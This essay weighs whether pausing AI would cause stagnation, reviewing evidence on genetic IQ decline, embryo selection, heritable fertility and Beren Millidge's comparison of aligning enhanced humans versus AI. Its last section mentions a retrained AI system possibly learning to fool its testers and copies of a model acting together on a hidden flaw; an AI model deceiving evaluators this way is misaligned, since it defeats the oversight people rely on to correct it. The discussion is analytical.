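The evidence from other countries is less clear. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports that several genetic scores in a British sample of about 410,000 people rose or fell by around 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. The pace was similar in Iceland, but emigration and the kind of people who volunteer for such studies could explain some of the British change. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that selection on education ran in opposite directions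 in men and women, and cites similar patterns in the Nordic countries. Where better-educated women have fewer children but better-educated men have more, the two effects partly cancel, because children inherit genes from both parents.

The direction of selection can also change over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that selection had raised the genetic predictor of schooling over the long run, the opposite of what happened in twentieth-century Iceland. That fits Karlin's expectation that a poorer world might reverse the decline. The support is weak, though, because hardly anyone went to school during most of that period, so selection must have been acting on something else. Many of the same variants also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes.

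A slow genetic decline is therefore likely in at least some countries, but environmental changes have moved test scores much faster. Psychologists usually put the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores over much of the twentieth century, at about 3 points per decade, or ten times the estimated genetic loss. It may not continue, however, and the Astral Codex Ten post suggests that it affects slightly different skills from the genetic decline.

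### What a small decline does to the number of exceptional people

A small drop in the average greatly reduces the share of people with very high scores. A loss of 0.3 points per decade comes to 3 points in a century. If the spread of scores stays the same, the share of people above 145 then falls by about half, from 1 in 740 to 1 in 1,460. This is the best reason to take Karlin's worry seriously.

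A commenter in the 2023 discussion thought that the number of very able people was rising because able people increasingly have children with each other. If the average IQ fell from 100 to 97, a small rise in the standard deviation, from 15 to 16, would keep the share of people above 145 where it is today. Karlin asked whether such pairing could cancel out regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional parents to have less exceptional children. It doesn't have to for the spread in the population to stay the same or widen, because ordinary parents also have some exceptional children.

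But once couples stop becoming more alike, the spread stops widening within a few generations, while selection can go on lowering the average. Pairing by education also concentrates the relevant genes only to the extent that education reflects them, and *The Bell Curve Revisited* found no sign in American data that genetic scores predicted schooling better among people born later. So the commenter may be right about the next few decades but not about the centuries Karlin has in mind.

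The same commenter's other reply was that embryo selection worth a couple of points would outweigh the decline several times over. That is true for the families who use it, but for a whole population it depends on how many do:

share of births needed = loss per generation ÷ average gain per selected child

The Icelandic estimate implies a loss of about 0.9 points per 30-year generation. If selecting among ten embryos gains 2.5 points, as the British twin data imply, about 36% of all births would have to involve selection to offset this loss. If it gains 7.1 points, as Nucleus's claimed accuracy implies, 13% would be enough. Either share would require far more IVF than people use now. A much smaller number of users could still maintain the number of exceptional people if most of those users were very able couples.

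Karlin answered that a taboo might prevent genetic enhancement. Professional bodies oppose embryo selection for IQ, but American companies now sell it, so the taboo has not taken hold everywhere. The taboo would have to cover nearly every country with good clinics and last for generations to produce the future Karlin fears.

### Would innovation stall?

According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the number of researchers has grown about tenfold since the early 1900s, while science has moved at about the same speed or a little slower. The easier discoveries were made first. If that pattern continues, each century will need ten times as many researchers as the last to keep the same pace, and if the number stayed constant, progress would fall to a tenth of its speed. The post includes the caveat that this figure is probably far off.

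Halving the share of exceptional people would matter less than a tenfold increase in the difficulty of research. The increase in difficulty alone would require ten times as many researchers, and halving the share would raise that to the equivalent of twenty times as many. Karlin could therefore be right that a world without AI or enhancement would stagnate, but most of the slowdown would come from harder problems and the end of population growth, rather than the cause he emphasizes. It would happen even if nobody's genes changed.

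A smaller population would not necessarily lose the advanced economy it already has. *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (2025), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, cites projections that low fertility could reduce the world's population to one billion around 2400. It argues that this need not end modern civilisation, because in the twentieth century the rich countries of the OECD produced most of the world's industrial output and new technology with a fraction of its population. But those countries were working on easier problems than those that remain, so their record is better evidence that a billion people could maintain an advanced economy than that they could keep improving it at today's rate.

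How long the restrictions last matters at least as much. Yudkowsky's proposed stop had no end date, but he suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, and the commenter who argued with Karlin probably would not have wanted a pause longer than that. Thirty years of the Icelandic trend would lower average IQ by about 0.9 points and reduce the share of people above 145 by a little under a fifth. That is a real loss, but far less than centuries of stagnation. Karlin's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, so it depends heavily on his worry that restrictions would harden into a cult.

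### Would the population grow back to its limits?

The United Nations assumes that fertility in rich countries will fluctuate around a stable long-term level. Collins and Page, in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replace that assumption with one from evolutionary biology. People from large families tend to have slightly more children themselves, partly for genetic reasons, and they make up a disproportionate share of each generation. Average fertility should therefore creep upwards:

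change in fertility every five years = (h² ÷ 6) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences in family size due to genes. Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, the middle of the usual estimates. They divide by 6 because a generation lasts about six five-year periods. θ is the average size of the family that children grow up in, which is larger than f because big families contain more children. If one couple has one child and another has three, the average couple has two, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5.

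Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of random events. In that case θ − f is always exactly 1, so fertility rises by 0.05 children every five years, or one child per woman per century, however low it was to begin with. By the end of this century the difference is already large in Europe and North America:

| Median projection | UN-style model | Heritable fertility |
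|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | 800 million |

Collins and Page put the chance that world population stabilises this century at under 5%, but their starting point now looks high. Niskanen Center's *the global fertility collapse* reports that population is expected to plateau at around 10 to 11 billion, and that birth rates kept falling after they were low enough to avert a Malthusian catastrophe.

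Family size may also run in families less strongly than the model assumes. A heritability of 0.3 implies that each extra sibling goes with about 0.3 more children of one's own. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that each extra sibling went with only about 4% higher fertility, or 0.08 children for someone who would otherwise have two. With 0.08 instead of 0.3 in the formula, European fertility would rise from about 1.6 to only about 1.8 by 2100 and would not return to the replacement level of 2.1 until roughly 2200. Karlin's rebound could still happen on this evidence, but it would start much later, after a long decline.

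Some small groups pass on large families very reliably, which an average can hide. The Amish have about seven children per family, few of them leave, and their numbers double about every 20 years. The Astral Codex Ten post extends current trends to 2250 and gets 450 million Amish and 100 million Orthodox Jews in an American population of about a billion. This growth comes mostly from upbringing and community, so it doesn't depend on how heritable fertility is. The projection requires that Amish children continue to stay, and that there is land and work for a thousand times as many of them.

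New ways of living could also keep fertility low. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which small families last only if a society keeps inventing lifestyles that favour them. Collins and Page accept this and suggest that very attractive virtual reality, for example, could lower fertility again. This makes Karlin's scenario more coherent, because a society that had stopped inventing might also produce fewer new reasons to have small families.

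In this scenario, population growth would offset the genetic decline for as long as the economy could educate and feed the extra people. If the population doubled in a century while the share of people with IQs above 145 halved, their number would not change. Once the economy reached its limit, it would be in the state Clark describes in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, where births have to equal deaths in the long run, as they did until about 1800. An industrial society could return to that state only if population growth outpaced innovation for a very long time and nobody chose to limit that growth. Collins and Page doubt that population will settle at a sustainable level by itself, but they allow that politics or culture might restrain it.

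### Would enhanced people be safer than AI?

Success on either route would probably prevent this stagnation. AI would make research depend less on the number of able people, while enhancement would produce more of them. In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates very roughly that enhancement would cost $100,000 per child. At that price, $1 trillion a year, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for 10 million enhanced children a year. Millidge thinks millions of people as able as the greatest geniuses in history could change the world almost as much as superintelligent AI.

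Millidge nevertheless argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. A society that relied on them for its science and economy would in effect hand them its future, so it would need to be sure that they cared about everyone else. Evolution has already given humans drives for status, power and self-preservation, and some very clever people lie and scheme. Developers, by comparison, have several advantages with AI:

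- They know what data and rewards they trained a system on, whereas nobody knows in detail how genes and upbringing produce a person's values.
- They can read much of a system's reasoning without its knowledge. Brain scans reveal far less, and the person always notices.
- They can pause a system, return it to an earlier version or retrain it. A failed experiment in raising a kind person takes 20 years, and nobody can rerun it.
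- They need to align one set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and can then copy it. Every enhanced child would be different.

The two routes also differ morally. Most people would accept shutting down a dangerous AI system, but Millidge asks what anyone could ethically do if 10% of a generation of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

A common reply is that enhanced people would at least share human psychology. Millidge answers that human values are mostly cultural and pass through language, so language models can learn them too. He may be right that they can learn what people value, but knowing a moral code is different from being motivated by it, as his own example of the clever sociopath shows. Centuries of experience give some idea of how often ordinary people turn out dangerous and how well laws and upbringing restrain them, but there is no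 comparable record for superhuman AI.

That experience is a better guide to small enhancements than to large ones. People with IQs 30 points above average are already common, and they have not taken over the world. Nobody has lived alongside a population 100 points above average, and institutions can restrain ambitious people partly because those people's rivals are about as clever as they are. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger against a successor species than against a generation with more good scientists.

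Developers' ability to copy an AI could also be a weakness, because every copy would share any hidden flaw in the weights, and the copies could all act on it at once. Enhanced people with different parents and upbringings would be less likely to fail in the same way, and some could expose or resist the others. They also could not copy themselves. Even at Millidge's 10 million births a year, it would take 20 years to produce 200 million enhanced people, and only the oldest would have reached adulthood. Millidge accepts that the first births would give society 10 to 20 years' warning.

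Pausing and retraining help only while people are still in control and can tell that something is wrong. Millidge concedes that a system that appears to have improved after retraining may have learned to fool its testers. His comparison shows that AI is easier to experiment on, but the total danger also depends on how quickly a mistake spreads and how much time people have to correct it, and enhanced humans look safer on both counts.

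How much that extra safety is worth depends on whose future is at stake. Millidge expects the biosingularity to take at least 40 to 50 years, too late for many people alive now who hope to live longer. But over 10,000 years of progress, a 40-year delay takes up only 0.4% of the time. Waiting would then be worthwhile if it cut the total risk of permanent catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points, counting any risk from wars, pandemics or enhanced people themselves during the wait. There is little room for such a reduction if the risk from AI is 1%, as Karlin estimates, but far more if it is as high as Yudkowsky thinks.
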